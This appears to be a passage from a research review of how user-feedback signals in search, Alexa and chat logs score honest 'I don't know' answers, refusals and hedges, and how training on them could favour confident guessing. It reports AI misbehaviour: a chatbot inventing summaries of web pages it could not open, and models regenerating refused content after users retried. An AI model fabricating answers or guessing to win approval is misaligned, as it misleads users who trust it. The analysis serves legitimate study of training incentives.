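The measure may also work less well if an update makes the system abstain more often. Hwang and colleagues warn that changes to the page can directly alter reading time and scrolling, regardless of any effect on success. Replacing a paragraph with a one-sentence abstention would shorten reading time whether or not users preferred it.

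### When the search engine asks a question

Another way to handle uncertainty is to ask what the user means. For some queries, Bing shows a question such as "What version of Windows are you looking for?" with a few answers to choose from. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) analysed 74.6 million displays of these questions. They found 16.6 percent less dissatisfaction in sessions where users engaged with the question than across Bing as a whole. They counted a session as dissatisfying if the user left a clicked page quickly or submitted a similar query within a short time, such as five minutes.

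This doesn't show that the questions made people happier, because users chose whether to click on an answer, and those who did may have been more patient or had clearer needs. In an invented example, half of all searches are easy and leave 20 percent of users dissatisfied, while the other half are hard and leave 40 percent dissatisfied. The overall rate is 30 percent. If three quarters of the people who click on a clarifying question are doing easy searches, their rate is 25 percent, which is 16.7 percent lower than the overall rate even though the question has no effect.

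The comparison also mixes different kinds of query. Bing never showed the question when someone wanted to reach a particular website, or for many other queries. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully representative. A fairer test would show the question to a random half of eligible users and compare everyone in both groups, including people who ignored it. The researchers point out that even this would be hard to interpret, because clicking on an answer starts a new search.

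At most, the finding suggests that admitting uncertainty doesn't necessarily annoy users when the system also offers an easy next step. It doesn't cover refusals or hedged answers. Bing also showed its usual search results below the question, so users could get results without answering it.

### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

A voice assistant often has no list of results to click on, so Amazon looked at what people said next. According to Scientific American's *How Alexa Learns*, if a customer cuts Alexa off, rephrases the request and lets the second response play out, this strongly suggests that the first request should have had the same response.

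*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that used this idea to repair requests automatically. In its example, Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up, but others try again until Alexa hears "play imagine dragons". By pooling three months of logs from millions of customers, the system learned to replace the first request with the second before Alexa tried to interpret it.

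It treated each session as a path from one request to the next that ended in either success or failure. For an original request $s$ and a possible replacement $t$, the system considered a rewrite if

$$P(+\mid t)\sum_{n} P_n(t\mid s) > P(+\mid s)$$

$P(+\mid t)$ is the chance that a session ends successfully right after request $t$, and $P_n(t\mid s)$ is the chance that a customer who starts with $s$ reaches $t$ in exactly $n$ steps. The left side is high if many people move from $s$ to $t$ and stop there, apparently satisfied. The system picked the candidate with the highest value.

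The rewrites worked well by Amazon's measures. Annotators judged 93.4 percent of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. In a live experiment lasting more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by over 30 percent, and the rewrites that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1.

The failures are more relevant to honest abstention. The system learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for "carter four", a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that such errors can arise when a request often fails for a while and users settle for something similar. In the log, the substitute then looks like what they wanted all along. Similarly, if people accept an answer to a slightly different question, a chat assistant could learn to give that answer in the first place.

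Once the system is live, its rewrites also affect the next round of data. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) found that earlier versions made more errors over time because they ignored this. A version that tracked how well each rewrite performed reduced failures by up to 31 percent.

### How Alexa's "I don't know" was counted

Ponnusamy and colleagues counted a session as successful unless the customer ended it by telling Alexa to stop, or left after Alexa had been unable to handle the request. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* gives "Sorry, I don't know that one" as an example of a response that marks a session as a failure.

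An abstention could therefore never count as a success. If the customer left, the session failed, and if they asked something else that worked, only the new request counted as a success. A wrong answer counted as a success if the customer didn't object. In the bandstand example, leaving after "I don't know" would count as a failure, while leaving after hearing an invented name would count as a success. The quitting rules for social chatbots, by contrast, counted leaving against a response regardless of its content.

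Other Alexa teams also used the wording of the response. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) describes a model that detected an apology combined with a negation, as in "sorry I don't know how to do that", to identify requests that Alexa hadn't fulfilled. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists "I don't know that one" among the useful signs of dissatisfaction, but notes that it isn't strictly user behaviour. The phrase isn't implicit feedback under the definition used for chat assistants, because it comes from the assistant.

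This made sense for much of what Alexa did. A customer who asks for Imagine Dragons wants a song that exists, so an apology usually means something went wrong. When a question has no known answer, the same apology may be the best response, but the wording alone doesn't show which case applies.

Park, Li and colleagues tried to focus on failures they could fix. Their system first flagged requests that seemed to have left the customer dissatisfied. A second model then kept the cases where interpreting the request differently might help. In samples that annotators checked, this filtering raised the share of misinterpreted requests from 14 to 39 percent and cut the share where Alexa had understood correctly but responded badly from 25 to 11 percent. Such a filter would probably also remove some honest abstentions, since reinterpreting an unanswerable question would not produce an answer.

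The updated system still made mistakes. When a customer asked whether the Collard Festival was happening that day, Alexa originally treated it as a general question and said, "Sorry, I'm not sure." The updated system treated it as a request to check the customer's calendar, which the annotators considered worse. They compared the two systems on 2,000 requests that the systems interpreted differently, and preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196. Most of the rest were ties.

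Amazon's automatic measure gave a more favourable result. In a live test, among requests that the two systems interpreted differently, the share flagged as failures fell from 72.9 to 42.2 percent. The results aren't directly comparable because the samples were different. But a detector that treats apologies as a sign of failure could give a better score to a system that apologises less, even when its interpretation is no better.

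*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon collected 1.3 million data points by having Alexa ask customers questions such as "Did I answer your question?" Alexa skipped the question after responses that began "I'm sorry", so annotators had to judge those exchanges instead. Asking customers in those cases could have shown how they felt about an honest "I don't know".

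*Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021) reports that Alexa's definite tone made people slower to realise that it had made a mistake, and suggests that it should sound less certain when it is less confident. This is the only finding here that bears on hedging, and it comes from informal observation. If it holds more widely, a wrong answer would draw fewer immediate complaints when stated plainly than when hedged.

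### How these rules would score an honest abstention

Applied to a chat assistant, the rules would treat an honest abstention in different ways:

| What happens after "I don't know" | How the rule interprets it | Effect on the abstention's score |
|---|---|---|
| The user rewords the question within five minutes | Dissatisfaction | Lowers it, even if the assistant suggested the new wording |
| The user leaves, under the old click-based rule | Failure | Lowers it, even if the user was glad of an honest reply |
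| The user leaves, under a rule that counts leaving without asking again as success | Success | Raises it, even if the user gave up |
| The user leaves after a quick look, under a model that uses reading time | Probably failure | Probably lowers it, because there is little to read |
| Anything, under a rule that looks for an apology | Failure | Lowers it whatever the user does |

Asking again is the most reliable sign of dissatisfaction in the search studies. But it is also a sensible reaction to an honest "I don't know", because the user still needs an answer and rephrasing the question takes almost no effort.

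Leaving is more ambiguous, and misreading it can make abstentions look better or worse than they should. Counting every departure as a success, as in the earlier calculation, makes them look better. The newer models are designed to distinguish satisfied users from those who gave up, using signs such as time spent reading an answer. An abstention has no answer to read, so the more these models rely on such signs, the more likely they are to count a user who accepted "I don't know" as one who gave up.

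## Experiments on how people react to refusals and hedged answers

Search and voice-assistant logs can't show how a user would have reacted to a different response to the same question. Experimenters can test this by giving some people a correct answer, others a false one and others a refusal. The most direct experiment of this kind covers refusals. Studies of hedged answers mostly measure whether people trust and follow advice, which is less direct evidence of how they would behave in a chat.

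### Refusals compared with false answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a public test with reference answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the responses in advance, and for each question a participant saw a correct answer, a false answer or a refusal. The refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." In two of the five groups, the assistant also explained that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

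| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals | Average satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Rare refusals, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Rare refusals, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent refusals, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent refusals, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

Only the explained refusals are clearly honest abstentions, because without the explanation, participants couldn't tell whether the assistant lacked the answer or was withholding it.

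In all four groups that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. The published differences imply average ratings of roughly 3.75, 3.0 and 1.45. On the exam scale used earlier, where a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, a false answer would score about 0.67, so an assistant trained on these ratings alone would score higher by guessing than by abstaining, even when it was certain to be wrong.

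Participants had some idea which answers were false, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, again on a five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgements, and that people may value a definite answer even when they doubt it.

The averages could also mean that people prefer a refusal to a mistake they notice, and that false answers did better overall only because most of them went unnoticed. The false answers received an accuracy rating of about 3.1, slightly above the midpoint, so many participants probably believed them. If 70 percent of the false answers passed for correct ones and earned the same 3.75 for satisfaction, the other 30 percent would have averaged only 1.25, less than the refusals. Comparing participants' satisfaction with the false answers they believed and the ones they doubted would help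 to separate the two explanations.

### What an explanation changes

When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction substantially, from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Even a rare, explained refusal satisfied people much less than a false answer did.

Frequency itself may not have caused the difference. The study used only two explanations, so people in the frequent group saw each one twice and may have grown tired of the wording. Unexplained refusals scored about the same whether they were rare or frequent, but at 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1, their scores had little room to fall.

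Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an assistant's other answers seem more trustworthy when it sometimes admits it can't answer. Participants rated the answers of assistants that refused as no more accurate than those of the assistant that never did, at least within one session of about 17 minutes.

On the other hand, refusals didn't significantly lower people's opinion of the assistant as a whole. At the end of the session, participants rated qualities such as its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. The combined score was similar in all five groups. A company that scores individual responses might therefore penalise refusals heavily, while one that tracks whether people keep using the assistant might penalise them little or not at all. But participants' stated intentions after a short paid study are weak evidence of whether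 they would keep using the assistant.

People who strongly prefer definite answers to ambiguity were an exception. They rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They also saw less difference in accuracy between correct and false answers than other participants. Their overall ratings would favour an assistant that always answers, although they may be less likely than others to notice when it is wrong.

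The study provides limited evidence about implicit feedback. Participants gave explicit feedback by rating responses when asked, and the responses were fixed, so nobody could rephrase a question or request another answer. Every question had a known answer, so a refusal was never the best possible response. Participants also hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together has a much better reason to prefer "I don't know" to a guess.

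### Other ways to word a refusal

Other experiments suggest that people dislike short, unexplained refusals. In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a model couldn't do what a user asked or had a policy against it. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones.

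In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The best alternative to a flat safety refusal was a partial answer, which gave general information without details that someone could act on and reduced negative perceptions by more than half. People's reasons for making the request hardly affected their reaction. Safety refusals also do badly in user votes on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models.

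Something similar might work for honest abstention. An assistant that doesn't know who designed a bandstand could still say when the park opened, if it knows, and where the building records are likely to be. Participants in Zheng's study didn't judge responses like this, and a user who wanted the architect's name might find the extra facts irritating.

Better wording also won't help in training if the reward model doesn't score it higher. Zheng and colleagues found that six reward models undervalued partial answers and that nine leading language models rarely gave such answers. Even if a developer collects feedback from users who prefer a more helpful refusal, that preference could therefore be lost when a reward model scores the responses.

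### Hedged answers to medical questions

A hedged answer still gives users something to act on, so experimenters can measure whether people rely on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw responses presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, though the researchers had taken them almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot. Half the responses were wrong. Participants could check the linked sources or search the web before submitting their own answers.

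One group saw only answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and a third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems..." The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half | No AI |
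|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Participants answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system. Impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically insignificant effects on agreement and accuracy, and didn't reduce people's wish to use it. Training on any signal that tracks this wish would therefore favour impersonal hedges, even though first-person hedges did more to protect people from wrong answers.

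An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that random hedges helped because they prompted people to check the answers, which exposed some of the mistakes. In the first-person group, participants overruled 52.0 percent of the wrong answers that came with a hedge and 43.6 percent of those that didn't. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy only from 92.2 to 89.2 percent. People who saw no hedges overruled 33.0 percent of the wrong answers, so seeing some hedges may have made people more careful about every answer.

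If overruling a wrong answer counts as detecting it, these hedges raised the detection rate, perhaps by enough to make plain answers score better than hedged ones. Under the hypothetical reaction rates used earlier for hedged and plain answers, a rise from 33 to 52 percent would make a plain answer score better at every level of confidence. With a rise from 43.6 to 52 percent, a hedged answer would still score better when the chance of being right was below about 49 percent.

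### Doubting yourself and describing the uncertainty

Psychologists have found that people distinguish between an unsure adviser and an uncertain forecast. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice before predicting an event. Some advisers said "I am not sure, but I think" before forecasting that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game. Others gave a 57 percent chance of a win, called the Cubs "more likely" to win or predicted a range of scores (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020).

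Participants thought less of advisers who said they were unsure, but not of advisers who gave probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain. The exception was "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

This fits the difference between first-person and impersonal hedges in the medical experiment. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7 percent of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4 percent of those who saw impersonal ones. An assistant could likewise describe the evidence rather than its own ignorance, replacing "I'm not sure, but possibly the borough surveyor" with "the only source I found names the borough surveyor, without giving evidence." This would be honest only if the assistant had actually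 found such a source.

But nobody knows the outcome of a baseball game in advance. The results on forecasts may therefore carry over better to other questions with no known answer, such as the date of the next earthquake, than to questions that somebody can probably answer but the assistant can't, such as who designed the bandstand.

Some phrases also discourage people from relying on an answer far more than others. In an experiment with trivia questions, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that 4 percent of participants relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The figure was 16 percent for a phrase that mentioned "some uncertainty" before offering a guess, 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received about 25 judgements, so small differences between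 phrases mean little. In the paper's count of hedges produced by chat models, "I'm not sure" appeared 2,338 times. If training penalises hedges that make people less willing to rely on an answer, this phrase would be among the first it removes.

People relied on hedged answers much more in the medical experiment, where about 73 percent of participants agreed with an answer that began with a first-person hedge. But a full paragraph with links to sources followed the hedge, and participants could reach the same answer through their own research.

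### A useful hedge that lowers acceptance

Experiments with a puzzle give the clearest example of a hedge that helps the user but would look bad in a log. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person can see a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI can see the 24 available pieces but not the pattern. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one and reply only that it has placed the piece.

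The researchers had 210 people take the instructor's position and judge recorded moves by GPT-4.1, only about 36 percent of which were right. Participants could accept a move, ask the AI to change it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Most couldn't see the board. One group read GPT-4.1's original messages, and another read messages that also described the chosen piece precisely. A third group read these descriptions with hedges added on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones.

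Acceptance of the wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 59 percent with the description alone to 34 percent. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79 to 74 percent, which was not statistically significant. People made decisions about as well as another group who could see the board.

The next table covers all moves, including wrong ones without a hedge. The last column is an invented score of 1 for accepting a right move, −1 for accepting a wrong one and 0 for anything else.

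| Messages | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | All moves accepted | How smooth the interaction seemed (1 to 5) | Average score per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 4.08 | −0.21 |
| With a description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 63.8% | 3.38 | −0.08 |
| With a description and well-placed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 50.6% | 3.29 | +0.04 |
| With a description and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54.4% | 3.33 | −0.10 |

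If acceptance were the reward, the original messages would score highest by a wide margin, because people who saw them accepted almost everything. The well-placed hedges would score lowest because they stopped people from accepting mistakes. People also found the interaction smoothest with the original messages, so training on satisfaction ratings could favor those messages too.

Rewarding acceptance also gives the AI no reason to learn when to hedge. Hedging lowers acceptance by 25 percentage points when the move is wrong and by some amount when it is right, so the AI always scores better without the hedge, however unsure it is. To reward a good hedge, a company would need to know which moves were right or wait for a later signal, such as whether the finished puzzle matched the pattern.

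The researchers could place hedges well because they knew which moves were wrong. When they relied on GPT-4.1's own estimate of its uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69 percent) were wrong. This was little better than hedging at random, since 64 percent of all moves were wrong. Acceptance of the 13 correct moves that were hedged fell from 87 to 49 percent. Participants in the medical experiment benefited from random hedges because they could look up the answer, but most people judging the puzzle had no way to check.

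The hedges that language models produce unprompted identify wrong answers somewhat better than this, but are still unreliable. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0 percent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2 percent of answers without a hedge. About three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Users who react badly to hedges may therefore have a fair complaint, since hedged answers are often right. But training that removed every hedge would also remove a weak sign that an answer may be wrong.

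### What people do after a hedge

No published experiment appears to have given people hedged and plain answers in a live chat and counted how many rephrased their question, regenerated the response or left. Studies of hedging measure related outcomes, which could differ from these actions in practice.

The puzzle experiment comes closest to measuring reformulation. With well-placed hedges, participants chose to give a more specific instruction on 17.0 percent of moves, up from 10.8 percent with descriptions alone, and to ask for an explanation or check on 12.3 percent, up from 8.0 percent. They were responding to a recorded conversation, so the AI never reacted to their choices. If people behave the same way in a real chat, a labeller that treats a restated request as dissatisfaction would count many useful hedges as failures. In these cases, the person has noticed a possible misunderstanding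 and is trying to clear it up, which is the purpose of the hedge.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34.1 percent of hedged answers and 23.0 percent of plain ones. A chat log wouldn't contain those searches. It would show only that the user had paused or left, which some rules count as success and others as failure.

Impersonal hedges also increased the average time per question from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes. A model that treats a longer stay as a sign of satisfaction, as some models developed for search do, might score the hedge favourably, although the extra time in this experiment more likely reflected caution. Both measures come from people who had to answer each assigned question before moving on, whereas a person at home can give up.

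### Wording, frequency and stakes

Wording affects how people react to both refusals and hedges, but it seems to matter more for hedges. Explaining a rare refusal closed only about two fifths of the gap in satisfaction between a refusal and a false answer. By contrast, people liked forecasts with a stated probability as much as confident ones, and sometimes more. A developer could plausibly find a hedge that users don't mind, but a refusal that they like as much as an answer would be harder to find.

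There is much less evidence about how the frequency of refusals and hedges affects people's reactions. Nahar and colleagues compared two refusals with four among 18 responses, and Kim and colleagues hedged half the answers without varying that share. People might react differently to an assistant that hedged only occasionally, particularly if its hedges usually turned out to be justified. To learn that, participants would need to see repeatedly that they had been right to trust a hedge or wrong to ignore one, and these short studies gave them little chance to do so.

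None of these experiments tested whether changing the stakes made people more willing to accept uncertainty, but in some, researchers paid participants for accuracy, which gave them a reason to want honest advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) did so in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which reports 12 studies with 17,615 people, most of whom predicted sports results with advice from a statistical model. In 11 of the studies, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

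Having money at stake didn't make people avoid uncertain advice in those studies. But every forecast included a best guess, so the studies can't show whether people with something to lose would rather hear "I don't know" than a guess. To test that, participants would have to face real consequences for believing a false answer and learn of them soon enough to change what they did next.

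## What chat logs show after a refusal or a hedge

People in chat logs ask their own questions and can rephrase, complain or leave. If honest uncertainty annoys them, refusals should be more common just before complaints. Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern in two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and didn't find it.

### Refusals before complaints and praise

They took three samples of 1,000 turns from each collection: one where their detector had found negative feedback, one where it had found positive feedback and one at random. They then grouped the assistant's responses by meaning and looked for clusters of refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of responses in LMSYS and under 1 percent in WildChat, and the share was about the same before negative, positive and random follow-ups.

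Liu and colleagues conclude that users mostly give feedback on unsatisfactory answers rather than on refusals. This is a sound account of where complaints come from, because refusals are too rare to cause many of them. But training depends on what users do after each refusal, however rare refusals are. If refusals really make up equal shares of the groups compared, users who reply to a refusal complain about as often as users who reply to an average response. The data contain too few refusals to establish that. In LMSYS, each group contained only about 25, and even a difference between 25 and 37 wouldn't have been statistically significant. In WildChat, neither would a difference between 8 and 16.

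The groups also overlapped, because the detector misses about two thirds of feedback. When it sorted messages into positive, negative and no feedback, only 30 percent of those it labelled negative and 26 percent of those it labelled positive matched the researchers' labels. The random group must also have contained many complaints, because well over half of later messages in the hand-labelled conversations contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. All of this would make the three groups look more alike than they were.

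Clustering may have missed refusals as well. It should pick up stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", but if an assistant discussed the park's history before saying that the architect is unknown, its reply might be grouped with answers about parks. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used language models to label refusals one by one in English conversations from the same collections. By that count, Vicuna-13B, which produced most of the LMSYS conversations in Liu and colleagues' study, refused in 9.5 percent of its responses.

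Liu and colleagues didn't separate safety refusals from honest abstentions, and they didn't measure hedging. Their logs mostly come from Vicuna-13B and 2023 versions of GPT, which made more mistakes than current models. If users now complain less about answers, a refusal could stand out more than it did then.

Their findings about praise suggest the opposite. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others, and in those the researchers read, users tended to praise the assistant for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, some users praised a response to encourage the model to go further with a harmful task. This was one reason the researchers concentrated on negative feedback in their training experiments. These findings suggest that rewarding praised responses would discourage safety refusals, but they are weak evidence about honest abstention, because nobody praises an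 assistant for "not refusing" when it simply knows the answer.

### Users who leave after a refusal

Liu and colleagues could find feedback only where a user had written another message. Because the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants it, Kireyev could measure how refusals affect whether users write again. In one case, a user asked GPT-4 Turbo the same question about a Second World War game twice in a month. The user left when the model refused and continued when it answered.

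Kireyev compared many such cases across 15 models, matching requests by their content and by how risky a moderation system rated them. Thirteen combinations of model and log sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The study covers only requests that raised at least a slight moderation concern, so most of the refusals were probably safety refusals.

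Users of the model Koala-13B were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. After Kireyev used matching to adjust for the requests, the gap was 3 points and no longer statistically significant. People who make risky requests often leave early whatever the assistant does, so the unadjusted gap includes departures that would have happened without a refusal.

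Counting rewordings after honest abstentions probably has a similar problem, because assistants abstain more often on hard questions. Someone with a hard question may need several attempts even if the assistant answers every time, so a raw count would overstate how many rewordings "I don't know" causes. Comparing abstentions with answers to equally hard questions would help.

The users who stayed after a refusal were mostly still trying to get what they had asked for. Of their non-empty messages, 58 percent retried or rephrased the request and 20 percent tried to talk the model out of its restrictions. Complaints were eight times as common as after an answer. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41 percent of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model respond again, much like pressing the regeneration button, and the model often then produced what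 it had refused. A rule that treats another message as a sign of interest would count these users as engaged.

Reactions also depended on who was asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points after a refusal in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky requests. One version of GPT-4 Turbo lost 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones. That fits the experiments in which people preferred explained refusals, although the model may also have given short and long refusals to different kinds of requests.

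Kireyev suggests using the same method to study hedging. Researchers could also use it to compare honest abstentions with guesses, since a model may say in one conversation that it doesn't know who designed a bandstand and name an architect in another. But this comparison would require many people to ask nearly the same question, and models are more likely to answer popular questions correctly.

### Students who reworded or quit

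Kireyev's study covers only the next message. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period. Thirty-six undergraduates at an American university donated their ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024.

The researchers put about 7 percent of the turns they labelled in a category called "stated limitations". In some of these, ChatGPT honestly abstained, as when it said it had no information about events after September 2021. In others, it said it couldn't do something, such as look at a picture. The category is therefore closer to honest abstention than Kireyev's refusals are, but it measures abstention imperfectly and doesn't cover hedged answers.

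Some students reworded their requests. One asked ChatGPT why it was qualified to be a community assistant in a residential building, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer that interview question and got a usable outline. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. When it said it couldn't see the images, the student replied "dumbass" and the conversation ended.

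A labeller would probably count both reactions against the assistant, even though the first led to a usable answer.

Ammari and colleagues also tested whether the kinds of message in one week predicted how much a student used ChatGPT the next week. The figures below show the change in the number of interactions associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of message:

| Kind of message | Change in interactions the next week |
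|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologises for an error | +30.75 |
| ChatGPT gives a wrong or inconsistent answer | −9.37 |
| The student expresses frustration | −11.93 |
| ChatGPT states a limitation | −12.03 |
| The student revises a prompt after a misunderstanding | −12.62 |

Stated limitations were associated with at least as large a fall in use as wrong answers. Ammari and colleagues suggest this is because a student can challenge a wrong answer and get an apology and a correction, whereas ChatGPT doesn't treat a limitation as something to correct. If they are right, a company that rewards its assistant for return visits could end up favouring one that guesses and apologises when caught over one that admits the problem at the start.

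The evidence for this is weak, though. The model used dozens of message types to predict the behaviour of only 36 students, so the gap between −9.37 and −12.03 means little. Workload could also explain much of the pattern. A student with a big assignment may argue with ChatGPT, receive apologies and come back the next week because the assignment isn't finished.

A second analysis, of how long students kept using ChatGPT, gave the opposite result. Students who saw more stated limitations or more wrong answers were less likely to stop in any given week. But people who use a chatbot for longer have more time to run into its limitations. The analysis also treated the end of each donated history as the point where the student quit, even if the student kept using ChatGPT afterwards. Neither result shows that limitations caused students to stay or leave.

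### Votes against refusals and disclaimers

Chatbot Arena avoids one of these problems, differences in question difficulty, because users vote for the better of two models' responses to the same question. But the vote is explicit feedback, so it doesn't show whether people would rephrase the question or leave.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses sorted the rest into five kinds, and was right on 88 percent of a test set. The kinds include "ethical" refusals, which are safety refusals; "technical" refusals, which cite a lack of information or ability and so include honest abstentions; and responses with a disclaimer, which mention a limit but still try to answer.

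| Kind of response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, response length and similarity to the question, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Results about safety refusals may therefore overstate how much people dislike an honest "I don't know".

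Technical disclaimers are the closest thing to hedging in any of these studies. Pasch's example is a response that gives a likely Real Madrid line-up based on past matches, with a warning that the prediction isn't certain. Such disclaimers lowered the chance of winning by about 10 points, less than half the penalty for a technical refusal. Part of that penalty may be for wrong answers, since models tend to hedge more when they are wrong and Pasch didn't check which answers were correct.

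The missing information about correctness matters even more for refusals. If one response to a question about who designed the bandstand is "I don't know" and the other correctly names the architect, the second should win. The worry about training is that the second response could also win with a made-up name, and the published win rates combine the two cases. A refusal may also look worse next to an answer than it would alone, and a false answer does little harm to voters who are only comparing models.

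Longer ethical refusals did better with voters, but length made no significant difference to technical ones. Technical refusals did slightly better when their text was closer to the question. When an assistant honestly abstains, saying something relevant to the question may therefore help more than a long explanation of why it can't answer.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

Researchers can rarely tell from a log alone whether an assistant's answer was true. WildChat is an exception, because its chatbot could not open web pages or run programs. If it described the contents of a link, it was either relying on its training data or making them up.

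*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined chat logs about Python and found 450 conversations in which a user seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do, most often to read a web page. The chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in only about a quarter of the 221 conversations about web access. When one user asked it to look at a page of documentation, it replied with "key points from the linked website".

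Sometimes the user's next message showed that the chatbot had guessed wrong. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The chatbot couldn't open the file, so it guessed the column names. The program failed, and when the user returned with the error message, the chatbot told them to check the data. A labeller could use the complaint in this log as evidence against the guess.

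If a chatbot makes up a summary of a web page and the user believes it and leaves, the log looks the same as it would after an accurate summary. O'Brien and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell what users believed, and that some may have been testing the chatbot with requests they knew to be impossible.

### How far the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between Liu and colleagues' result and the others disappears once the users who leave are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users get an answer and 40 of them write again, 16 to complain. Another 100 get a refusal, and 27 write again, 11 to complain. About 40 percent of the follow-up messages are complaints in both cases, so a study of only those messages would find no difference, even though 13 more people left after the refusal.

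A company training on these logs could conclude that refusals do better or worse than answers, depending on what it counts as a failure. Refusals have 11 failures per 100 responses and answers have 16 if only complaints count, but these figures rise to 84 and 76 if a user leaving also counts.

Kireyev found far more complaints in messages that followed refusals than in those that followed answers, while Liu and colleagues found no link between refusals and negative feedback. Kireyev's result deserves more weight for risky requests, because Kireyev labelled each refusal individually and had over 3,000 replies to refusals to examine. The finding may not apply to ordinary questions, where people have less reason to argue with a refusal.

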